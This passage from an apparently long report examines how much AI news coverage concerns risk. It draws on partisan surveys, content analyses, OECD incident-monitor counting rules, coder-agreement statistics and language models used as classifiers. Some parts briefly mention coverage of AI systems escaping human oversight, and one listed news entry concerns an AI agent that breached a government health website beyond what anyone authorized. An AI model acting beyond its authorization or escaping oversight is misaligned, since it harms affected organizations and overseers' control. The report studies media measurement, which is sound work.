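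On other measures the parties are closer still. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025, found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans rated AI in the top two categories of risk to society. For benefits to society, the figures were 27.1% and 29.0%. Party lines are also less settled on AI policy than on other subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey.

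Party predicts people's views on particular effects of AI better than their views on AI in general. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, while 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected it to harm employment. A pollster using party to test for a hostile media effect would do better to ask about coverage of data centers than about coverage of AI.

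How much people use AI predicts their optimism about it better than their party does. In the same survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 9% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Heavy users were also more likely to have heard at least a moderate amount about AI (91%, compared with 53% of non-users). If the two groups described AI news differently, it would be hard to tell whether they had judged the same stories differently or seen different stories.

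Another problem is that most people aren't partisans about AI. In Annenberg's first survey, 7% (roughly 90 people) expected a very positive impact and 22% (roughly 290) a very negative one. The rest were in between or unsure. Opinions also vary by subject. A majority (57%) expected AI to help medical research, but in the summer survey only 6% expected it to help personal privacy. A question to the general public about "AI news" therefore mostly reaches people with mixed or mild views, who are the least likely to show a hostile media effect.

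### Talk among like-minded people

The people someone talks to, as well as their own attitudes, could make them think the news is against them. Eveland and Shah (2003) studied the role of these conversations in *The Impact of Individual and Interpersonal Factors on Perceived News Media Bias*. In June 2000, 1,902 Americans on a national mail panel rated their agreement with the statement "Most news media are biased against my views" on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 2.9, slightly on the side of disagreement.

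The panel members also reported how often they had discussed politics in the past year with "very liberal" and "very conservative" people. For conservatives, Eveland and Shah called talk with very conservative people "safe" and talk with very liberal people "dangerous", and for liberals the reverse. They left out the 37% of people who described themselves as middle-of-the-road, since nobody was clearly on their side. They then estimated how closely each factor went with perceived bias when the others, along with age, sex, education and income, were equal:

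| Factor | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|
| Identifying with the Republican party | .27 |
| Safe discussion | .15 |
| Political involvement | .11 |
| Strength of party identification | .06 |
| Political discussion in general | −.03 (not significant) |
| Dangerous discussion | −.05 (not significant) |

How much people talked about politics made no difference in itself to perceived bias, but talking with like-minded people did. The link was modest overall. With a coefficient of .15, a person one standard deviation above average in talking with like-minded people scored about 0.2 points higher on the six-point scale, and all the factors together explained only 12% of the variation in perceived bias. The link was strong among Republicans and almost absent among Democrats.

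Eveland and Shah's explanation is that people judge news by different standards because they learn what is normal partly from conversation. If nearly everyone they talk to shares their opinion, that opinion starts to seem like plain fact, and news that gives equal space to the other side seems slanted.

This could easily apply to AI. A safety researcher whose colleagues talk at lunch about losing control of AI may think a newspaper that runs one article a month on the subject is ignoring the main story. An engineer whose colleagues talk about what their new model can do may find the same article gratuitous, even if both have understood it correctly.

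But that explanation doesn't account for the difference between the parties, since Democrats also talk to like-minded people. Eveland and Shah suggest that conservatives were passing on the claim that the media are liberal. Watts and colleagues had earlier found that the share of Americans who saw a liberal bias in election coverage rose from 12% in January 1988 to 43% in November 1996. They traced the rise to news reports about claims of liberal bias, not to how favorably the press covered the candidates. If complaints about the media spread this way, a person could come to believe that the press is obsessed with AI doom by hearing it from friends, or from the press itself, without having read much AI coverage.

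### Why the survey cannot establish the cause

Eveland and Shah acknowledge that the influence could run the other way, since people who already think the media are against them may prefer to talk politics with friends who agree. The panel had answered an earlier questionnaire in February 1999, but the researchers used it only for ideology and some background details. They measured perceived bias and political discussion at the same time, so the survey can't show which came first.

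Some of the apparent effect of conversation may also come from how extreme people's ideology is. A very conservative person probably knows more very conservative people than a moderately conservative one does, and probably also finds more of the news objectionable. The researchers grouped "moderately" and "very" conservative people together, and did the same for liberals. They adjusted for the strength of people's party identification, but not for how extreme their ideology was.

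The types of discussion were also difficult to separate. People who had many safe discussions tended to have many dangerous ones too (r = .69), presumably because some people talk about politics a lot. Before any adjustment, even dangerous discussion was associated with slightly more perceived bias (r = .08). This association appeared to reverse only after the researchers adjusted for the other factors, and that result was not statistically significant.

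Researchers could test whether conversation changes how people judge AI coverage by randomly assigning participants to discuss AI with people who agree or disagree with them, then having everyone judge the same articles. Interviewing the same people several times would also help by showing whether their conversations changed before their opinion of the news did.

### Asking about amounts

Better questions would help even without an experiment. AI researchers, company staff and journalists differ in their work and their stake in the technology, so comparing their answers would be more informative than comparing those of voters for two parties. Pollsters could also ask directly about the amount of risk coverage. Eom and colleagues asked a similar question: what percentage of future public debate about AI policy should focus on science, and what percentage on the public's values? The average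 answers were 57% and 42%, so people are evidently willing to say how much attention a subject deserves.

A pollster could ask the same question about risks and benefits in the news, then ask what percentage of the coverage each gets now. If AI developers and safety campaigners gave different figures for current coverage, the pollster would still need to know what each group had been reading and what it counted as risk.

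## Content analyses of how much AI news concerns risk

Content analyses count what AI news contains, which is part of what the surveys lack. Most measure the tone of the news, and only a few measure how much of it concerns risk. These counts are still the best available check on complaints that the news is full of doom or hype.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

In 2018 Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analyzed eight months of AI reporting by six mainstream British news outlets. According to Nielsen's later summary, nearly 60% of the articles took an industry product, initiative or announcement as their starting point, and 33% of the unique sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. The researchers concluded that the coverage often amplified companies' claims about AI's value and gave little attention to what governments might do about it.

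These figures describe what prompted the articles and who spoke in them, not their tone or how much of the coverage concerned risk. A story about a company's new facial recognition system starts from an industry product even if every paragraph is about wrongful arrests. Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 other studies and, as Nielsen reports, found that coverage was mostly positive about AI and emphasized economics. However, much of this research relied on the New York Times, which was the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024).

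For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students read 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. They recorded whether each article emphasized benefits or costs. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Almost half of the articles came from the Wall Street Journal, the most favorable of the three newspapers. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be 42% and 40%.

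The balance between benefits and costs depended heavily on whom an article cited. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% emphasized benefits, compared with 46% of those that also cited other sources and 12% of those that cited no interested party. Interested parties included university researchers building the system as well as companies selling it. The choice of sources may not have caused the whole difference, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the developer. Of the articles that cited only interested parties, 21% still emphasized costs, because the journalists added their own criticism.

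Most of the "costs" in this study were not dangers. The most common, in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work very well. About a quarter of the articles mentioned concerns about power, regulation and oversight, another quarter bias and inequality, and a fifth surveillance or privacy. Only five of the 208 mentioned fears of mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Very few articles used the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", and those that did tended to criticize them as hype.

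Vicsek and colleagues call this coverage cautious. Grandiose language about AI was rare, and disappointment was more common. Their findings fit Hashim's complaint that journalists are dismissive of AGI, although he wrote after ChatGPT had changed what there was to cover. They fit the complaint about hype less well, because an article can emphasize benefits while making modest claims.

### The tone of recent coverage

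By far the largest recent count comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) used a machine-learning model to classify 293,729 articles published by mainstream outlets worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. Positive articles were the most common throughout the period, and fewer than 30% of articles were negative.

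The negative articles included reports of AI start-ups that went bankrupt or couldn't find investors, which are hardly warnings about AI. The search terms probably also affected the result. The English part of the collection included only articles that used a term such as "generative AI" or "large language model" in the title or roughly the first 300 characters. A story headlined "AI could wipe out humanity, experts warn" would have been left out if it used only "AI" in that opening text.

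*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* reports a sentiment analysis of 20,581 news headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. It found that 18.3% were positive and 5.1% negative, which leaves about three quarters neutral. The coverage could fairly be called optimistic, since positive headlines outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one, or mostly neutral. Headlines with a strong framing leaned toward opportunities. But a neutrally worded headline can still have an alarming subject, as in "Agency publishes guidance on AI and biological weapons."

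In *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), the Danish journalists Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg searched Denmark's print media and the websites of its two public service broadcasters for 2025, and found 498 articles that linked AI to a Danish company. They classified the articles by hand, judging only the headline and subheading, and rated 47% as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative. In a first trial with a five-point scale, all three agreed on the tone of just 25% of the articles, so they reduced the scale to three points.

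Some of the study's negative articles were about too little AI. Of the 27 articles about companies that used little or no AI, 78% were negative. That is about 21 articles, or a fifth of all the negative ones. In one headline from the negative group, "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry", the complaint seems to be that builders hadn't automated more. The study's findings are also limited to AI in companies, because it left out articles about AI in schools, politics or health care that had no clear business connection.

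Commercial monitoring firms report similar results in less detail. According to Medianet's *AI, work and the media* (2025), 71% of Australian media coverage of AI from January to August 2025 was positive, while social media conversations were mostly negative. Someone who followed AI mainly through social media would therefore have seen a much more negative picture than someone who read newspapers.

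The tone appears to have worsened since then. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the monitoring company CARMA, evaluated 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. The positive share fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. Part of this change may come from the choice of countries, since CARMA's 2025 sample had 12,000 articles from 37 markets.

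The shift matches the Ipsos polls, in which more Americans disagreed in 2026 than in 2025 that most AI coverage was favorable. If American coverage followed the global pattern, respondents may have noticed a real change. The more common answer would have been correct in both polls, because the positive share of coverage fell from 57% to 47%, which is less than half.

### Why tone does not reveal the risk share

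An article about risk can be positive, such as when it reports that a safeguard worked, and the negative articles about bankrupt start-ups had little to do with risk.

The relation between the two measures can be written as

risk share = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of positive, neutral and negative articles, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the proportions of each group that concern risk. Content analysts who measure tone report the first three numbers but not the last three. With the Danish tone figures of 47%, 32% and 21%, the risk share would be 34% if risk were the subject of 10% of the positive articles, 40% of the neutral ones and 80% of the negative ones. If the proportions were 0%, 10% and 50%, it would be 14%. The same tone is compatible with both.

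Tone can also change much faster than risk share. In Sanchis's figures, the share of negative articles more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while risks rose only from 28% to 33% of all mentions of AI's risks and opportunities. Journalists may have become harsher about subjects they were already covering, such as lawsuits, military contracts and layoffs.

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. A program labeled each sentence about AI by the kinds of situation it described, such as a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it.

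These labels also covered crime, weapons and deception, and the sentences did not always present AI as the source of the danger. A sentence about software that catches credit card fraud would count, although it presents AI as protection. The researchers therefore had two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before ChatGPT and half from after, and decide what part AI played. The first annotator thought AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the second gave 31% and 67.5%.

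The amount of coverage grew much more than the share that mentioned danger. In this collection, the average number of AI articles rose from 132 a month before the launch to 842 after it. Multiplying by the shares above gives about 50 articles a month with danger-related language before the launch and about 377 after, more than seven times as many. A reader who judged by the number of such articles could feel surrounded by talk of danger, even though the share of articles containing it had risen by only 7 percentage points.

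### Catastrophe, present harms and benefits

To compare catastrophe with other harms, researchers have to count each kind separately. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) did this for 42,853 English-language news articles that mentioned AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify the articles that described an effect of AI, summarize every negative effect, and sort the summaries into categories. The model found negative effects in 16,312 articles (38%).

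The researchers report each category as a share of those 16,312 articles. People who complain about AI coverage usually mean all of it, so the last column here divides by all 42,853:

| Kind of harm | Share of articles that describe a harm | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
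| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Harmful content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about one in 14 of the articles that described a harm, and about one in 36 (2.8%) of all articles. A single passage was enough to count an article in a row, and the same article could count in several rows. The share of articles mainly about existential risk was therefore far below 2.8%, unless journalists almost never mention the subject in passing.

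The smaller percentages are fairly rough. The researchers compared GPT-4o's choices with their own on 1,060 summaries and judged 14.6% of its choices plainly wrong. A few hundred misclassified summaries could noticeably change a category with about 1,200 articles, such as existential risk, but would matter little to one with thousands. The researchers also could not retrieve the text of most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge for access are probably underrepresented.

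Sanchis's breakdown for 2026 uses different categories but has similar results. Job losses made up 20% of the sources of distrust in the coverage, misinformation 19%, cybercrime 18% and loss of privacy 15%. AI systems that escape meaningful human oversight made up 13%, autonomous weapons 8%, and help with biological or chemical weapons 1%. If these proportions also hold for the third of mentions that concerned risk, loss of oversight accounted for about 4% of all mentions of risks and opportunities. Adding the two weapons categories would raise that to about 7%. Loss of oversight was the leading risk in Sanchis's analysis in 2025, but cybercrime and misinformation have since overtaken it.

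Benefits get more coverage than any of these. They made up 67% of the mentions in Sanchis's 2026 figures, and productivity at work was the most common benefit. In the three American dailies before ChatGPT, 57% of articles said that some AI system worked well, 29% mentioned economic benefits and 16% mentioned medical ones. Allaham and colleagues did not sort the positive effects in their much larger collection, so their data can't show how existential risk compares with benefits.

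Researchers who group coverage into themes also find discussion of extinction, but they don't measure its share of the coverage. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, identified six broad narratives in 1,662 English and Spanish articles from 2019 to 2024. Extinction was one strand of a narrative that set AI against humans, along with debates about whether machines can really think. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, an analysis of established American media, lists existential risk as one of five main fears, alongside disinformation, job displacement, biased algorithms and environmental costs. These fears don't necessarily get equal coverage, as the environmental row in the table above shows.

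### Comparing the counts with the complaints

Since these researchers counted different things, averaging their percentages would be meaningless:

| Study | Material | Period | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets | Eight months, published 2018 | Starting points and sources of articles | Nearly 60% started from industry news; 33% of sources from industry |
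| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US dailies | July 2021 – June 2022 | Emphasis of whole articles, by hand | 46% benefits, 37% costs |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, 18 free news sites | May 2022 – May 2023 | Danger-related language near "AI", by software | 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT, 44.8% after |
| Allaham and colleagues | 42,853 articles, 27 countries | January 2022 – October 2024 | Harms described, by GPT-4o | 38% any harm, 2.8% existential |
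| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | 293,729 articles on generative AI | January 2022 – July 2025 | Tone, by software | Mostly positive; under 30% negative |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 – July 2025 | Tone, by sentiment analysis | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | 498 Danish articles on companies | 2025 | Tone of headline and subheading, by hand | 47% positive, 21% negative |
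| Medianet | Australian media | January – August 2025 | Tone | 71% positive |
| Sanchis | 6,006 articles, 45 markets | January – June 2026 | Tone; mentions of risks and opportunities | 47% positive, 28% negative; 33% of mentions about risk |

None of these results comes close to Jensen Huang's claim that "90% of the messaging" is about doom and pessimism. Fewer than half of the articles met even the loosest criterion, danger-related language in a sentence about AI. But none of the studies in the table covered speeches or lobbying, which Huang may also have had in mind.

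The claim by Gebru and Nielsen that coverage is generally favorable and led by industry is better supported. Positive articles outnumbered negative ones in every study that measured tone, and Sanchis found that chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the leading commentators on AI in early 2026, compared with 14% for academics. But positive coverage's lead over negative coverage in Sanchis's sample had shrunk from 44 points to 19, so the claim was less true in 2026 than a year earlier.

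Content analyses give mixed support to Weiss-Blatt's complaint that extinction draws attention away from discrimination, inequality and environmental harm. In the articles that Allaham and colleagues analyzed, discrimination and bias appeared nearly twice as often as existential risk (in 13.0% versus 7.2% of the articles that described a harm). But existential risk appeared almost four times as often as environmental harm. Those articles predate much of the public opposition to data centers, but environmental impact still made up only 4% of the objections to AI in Sanchis's 2026 sample.

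The complaint also assumes that warnings about apocalypse displace AI's present dangers in readers' minds. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments at the University of Zurich and found that people remained aware of the present dangers when confronted with apocalyptic warnings, according to Huber. Editors still have limited space, so a story about extinction could replace one about a biased hiring tool even if it didn't make readers care less about bias.

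People who think the press neglects catastrophe can point to the 2.8% figure. Among readers who accept the count, one who shares Evan Hubinger's view of the odds of extinction will find that share far too low, while one who agrees with Gary Marcus could think it is plenty.

The most recent of these counts ends in June 2026, almost three months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and talk of extinction reached the evening news, so it can't show whether Marcus, Lennard and Bode were right about the coverage they objected to that September.

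## How the counting rules change the measured share of risk

Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 2.8% of all AI news articles, or 7.2% of those that described a harm. Of the 1,060 harm summaries they classified by hand, 38 (3.6%) concerned existential risk. People who disagree about whether the press is preoccupied with extinction can each honestly quote the figure, 7.2% or 2.8%, that better supports their view.

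Anyone who measures the share of AI discourse that concerns risk has to decide which texts to include, what to count, what to divide by, what qualifies as risk, and who does the classifying. Most of the options are defensible, so careful analysts can get very different results.

### Choosing the texts and the unit

The choice of texts affects the result before anyone rates them. In the Danish study of company news, researchers picked 498 articles from a set of 1,189 and rated 21% of the 498 as negative (Constructive Institute, *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025*, 2026). Those roughly 105 negative articles make up only 9% of the larger set, but its true negative share could be higher because nobody rated the other 691.

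The measured share of risk also depends on the unit an analyst counts. Suppose a newspaper prints a 1,000-word article under the headline "New assistant books your holiday", and 50 of the words describe a security flaw. An analyst who counts words finds that 5% of the article is about risk, while one who classifies headlines finds no risk. The whole article counts if the rule is to include any article that mentions a danger, but not if articles are classified by their main subject. If 40 outlets run the story, an analyst can count it as 40 articles or as one event.

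The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts events in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models decide which groups to include. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these.

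Under these rules, very little AI news concerns harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reports about 1,000 AI-related events a day and gives two figures for how many become incidents or hazards, "around 10" and an average of 30. The second fits recent growth better, since the list grew from about 18,935 entries on November 12, 2026 to about 19,660 in early December, or roughly 30 a day. The share is therefore roughly 1% to 3%, if there are still about 1,000 AI events a day.

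Allaham and colleagues found a negative effect in 38% of articles. The two studies cover different periods and outlets, but most of the gap probably comes from the counting rules. Allaham and colleagues would count an article on office software as describing a negative effect if a single sentence mentioned job losses. The OECD first runs its models on a summary of the whole event, which might well leave that sentence out.

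The same event can also be counted more than once. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days and acknowledges that later ones will probably end up as a separate event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

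They also searched the AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. A few of these described broad patterns instead of single cases, and a language model estimated that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

The figure of three is more useful to someone who wants to know how many separate cases journalists found. But the 77 entries may be a better guide to how much attention the subject got, since a reader might come across the same lawsuit six times. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as unresolved both when an incident ends and whether a recurring failure should count once or many times.

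### Ten entries under three definitions

On November 12, 2026, these were the first ten entries on the OECD's list, all dated November 10:

| Story | OECD's label |
|---|---|
| Scammers use AI-generated influencers to sell fake goods (Serbia) | Incident |
| Fraudsters imitate the writing style of hacked WhatsApp users (Turkey) | Incident |
| Qantas is to cut 850 jobs as it outsources work and adopts AI (Australia) | Incident |
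| Microsoft lobbies against a ban on Chinese data center parts (US) | Hazard |
| China's automated ports worry Western officials | Hazard |
| A man forges a £154 million takeover bid with ChatGPT (UK) | Incident |
| An official uploads photos of 189 committee members to ChatGPT (South Korea) | Incident |
| An ombudsman opposes automated reviews of disability decisions (Bulgaria) | Hazard |
| The head of the employment agency expects AI to cost 800,000 jobs (Germany) | Hazard |
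| The government announces an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website (Australia) | Incident |

If risk means anything harmful or potentially harmful, all ten entries count. If it means harm that has already happened, six do. If it means an AI system acting beyond what anyone authorized, which is closest to what people who fear catastrophe have in mind, only the Australian breach counts. If there were 1,000 AI events that day, the three definitions would give shares of 1%, 0.6% and 0.1%.

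Someone like Natasha Lennard, who cares about present harms, would probably start from the six, while someone like Mitch Howe would probably start from the one. A developer might object that most of the six are ordinary fraud, carelessness or cost-cutting in which somebody happened to use AI.

Several of the labels are also debatable. Qantas had announced its job cuts but not yet made them, so a strict coder would call that entry a hazard and count five incidents. The Australian breach happened in June, and the November news was about the new regulator. A coder who dates incidents by when the harm occurred would therefore leave the breach out of November, and the narrowest count would fall from one to zero.

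The early December entries on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* follow even looser rules. The hazards include a warning about human extinction from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, and Tesla's plan for worldwide self-driving by 2027. A romance scam in Taiwan is labeled an incident although bank staff and police stopped it before the victim lost any money, which seems more like a hazard under the OECD's definition. Two entries describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

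The OECD says its monitor tracks media discourse, so it makes sense to count warnings as hazards. But the number of hazards can rise because more people are giving speeches about AI, even if the technology has not become more dangerous.

### Counts and shares

By almost any count, reports of AI incidents are increasing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says the AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD's automated monitor found 435 in January 2026, more than the database's human editors recorded in all of 2025.

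The OECD nevertheless says on the monitor's page that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". In a January 2026 conference talk, it instead called the rate per AI-related event stable (OECD, 2026). The two statements may refer to different periods. The OECD also switched from older machine learning methods to language models in November 2024 and has been relabeling earlier entries, which could shift the trend slightly. Neither statement suggests that the share has risen along with the count.

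A count can rise while its share of the total falls if the total grows faster. For example, if incidents rise from 100 to 320 a month while all AI events rise from 5,000 to 20,000, the count more than triples but the share drops from 2% to 1.6%.

Analysts can also use a denominator other than all AI news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how attention shifts among them. A theme's share of those reports can fall even as the number of stories about it grows.

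The amount of use is a better denominator than the amount of news for judging whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues report that American crashes involving automated vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. "Crashes nearly doubled" and "the cars became safer per mile" would both be accurate headlines, though the second relies on a rough estimate of mileage.

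### What agreement between coders shows

Researchers usually check a codebook by having two people apply it independently. Suppose two coders read the same 100 articles and decide whether each is about risk. They both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80% of the articles, but some of that agreement is luck. Each coder said yes 30% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

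κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.52 is "moderate" and anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare subjects such as extinction. For example, two coders might read 100 articles. If both find extinction in one, neither finds it in 95, and each coder alone finds it in two of the remaining four, they agree 96% of the time. But they would agree about 94% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.31. A study may therefore report 96% agreement on a rare category even though its coders can hardly identify it.

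An average can also hide a category that people can't apply consistently. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people classified how organizations responded to AI incidents. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 overall but 0.17 for the category of protections against conflicts of interest.

High agreement between coders shows that a codebook is clear, but not that it measures the right thing. Suppose the rule is that an article concerns risk if it contains the string "risk". Two careful coders would reach a kappa of 1, but they would count an article that mentions an asterisk and leave out one that predicts human extinction without using the word "risk". Likewise, in the earlier conference example, one pair of coders could apply A's broad rule and another pair B's narrow one, with no disagreement within either pair, and the two pairs would still report 55% and 10%.

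Researchers can also raise agreement by using coarser categories, as the Danish journalists did when they cut their scale from five points to three. This is often sensible, but it discards distinctions that someone may care about.

### What word lists miss

The easiest way to measure tone is to have a program count the words in a text that appear on lists of positive and negative words. The results are easy to reproduce, and anyone can inspect the lists. But the count ignores how the words relate. "Engineers killed a dangerous feature before anyone was hurt" is good news, but it contains three negative words. "The model can now design pathogens faster than leading experts" contains no obviously negative word, and the program might even score "leading" as positive.

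If a word list treats "intelligence" as positive, every article that spells out "artificial intelligence" will score slightly more positive. Word lists also don't distinguish a writer's own views from quoted ones, so an article that quotes a prediction of doom to mock it may score the same as one that endorses it. Ryazanov and colleagues used a more sophisticated program but still needed human readers to judge whether AI was the source of the danger or the protection against it.

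*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) compares several ways of identifying how news articles frame their subject. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies generally fell short, but the researchers think such models can be good enough when a frame has its own vocabulary. Coverage of data centers might qualify, because it is full of words like "grid", "water" and "megawatts". Loss of human control is harder to identify, since writers describe it in many ways and often only imply it.

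### Language models as coders

Language models can take context into account, and they have improved quickly as coders. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), researchers tagged five AI incidents and compared the overlap between their tags, where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap averaged 0.71 among the people, but only about 0.55 between ChatGPT and the people. More recent tests put the models level with people or ahead. These are the average kappas:

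| Task | Between people | Between a language model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Does an entry describe a qualifying self-driving vehicle incident? (Mengesha and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Does an entry describe a qualifying chatbot incident? (Mengesha and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| How did organizations respond to an AI incident? (*When AI Fails, What's Next?*) | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other when each person makes idiosyncratic choices and the model's choices fall near the middle. Mengesha and colleagues had only three or four human coders per task, and they treat their result as a sanity check. One coder matched the model perfectly on the chatbot task, which made them suspect that the coder had seen its answers.

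Tests on AI news show how much the categories matter. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort negative effects of AI into seven broad categories. The model's average F1 score was 0.90 on 300 effects that people had classified. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of relevant items it found. One of the seven categories covers both safety failures and the limitations of AI systems, so a chatbot that can't do arithmetic might fall in the same group as one that escapes human control.

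Allaham and colleagues used finer categories, including a separate one for existential risk, and GPT-4o was much less accurate on some of them. It scored only 0.50 on risks related to AI governance. It identified 54% of the 65 summaries that the researchers had put in that category, and 46% of the summaries it put there were correct.

A low score does not always ruin a share, however. Those percentages imply that GPT-4o applied the governance label about 76 times, not far above the correct 65, because its false alarms roughly offset its misses. If s is the true share of a category, t the proportion of true cases that the model finds, and f the proportion of other items that it wrongly includes, then

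measured share = s × t + (1 − s) × f

When a category is rare, false positives can easily outnumber the articles correctly identified. If 3% of news articles concern extinction, and a model finds 90% of them but wrongly includes 3% of the rest, the measured share is 2.7% + 2.9% = 5.6%. That is nearly twice the true figure, even though the model classifies about 97% of all articles correctly.

Small errors can also reverse a comparison between groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 classification tasks from published social science. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models produced wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. That rate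 was lowest for detecting humor (5%) and exceeded 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology and frames, which are more like judging AI coverage.

The risk of using a model's labels had no correlation with how well human coders agreed, so a high kappa between people doesn't show that the labels are safe to use. A researcher could also have deliberately chosen among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions to produce a "significant" difference in 94% of the cases where none existed.

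Baumann and colleagues found that errors were most common where the evidence for a difference was borderline. The models they tested are now well behind the best, and current ones would presumably make fewer mistakes, but some comparisons will still be borderline. In Allaham and colleagues' data, harmful content appeared in 8.3% of the articles that described a harm and existential risk in 7.2%. Another model, or the same model with reworded instructions, might reverse that order.

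## Differences between news outlets and between countries

The simplest explanation for opposite complaints about AI coverage is that people read different coverage. How much this explains depends on how much outlets differ.

### Six countries

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares English-language news from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. Its three researchers, who also counted harms in 27 countries, searched a global news database for 40 AI-related terms and found 178,172 articles from suitable outlets. They could retrieve the text of only 31,252, because the rest were behind paywalls or no longer online. GPT-4o identified 12,385 of these (about 40%) as describing at least one negative effect of AI, and summarized each effect in a sentence. The researchers checked its summaries for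 50 articles and were satisfied with 48.

GPT-4o then sorted the 36,793 summaries into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. These are the percentages of each country's harm articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article could count in several rows:

| Kind of risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
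| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

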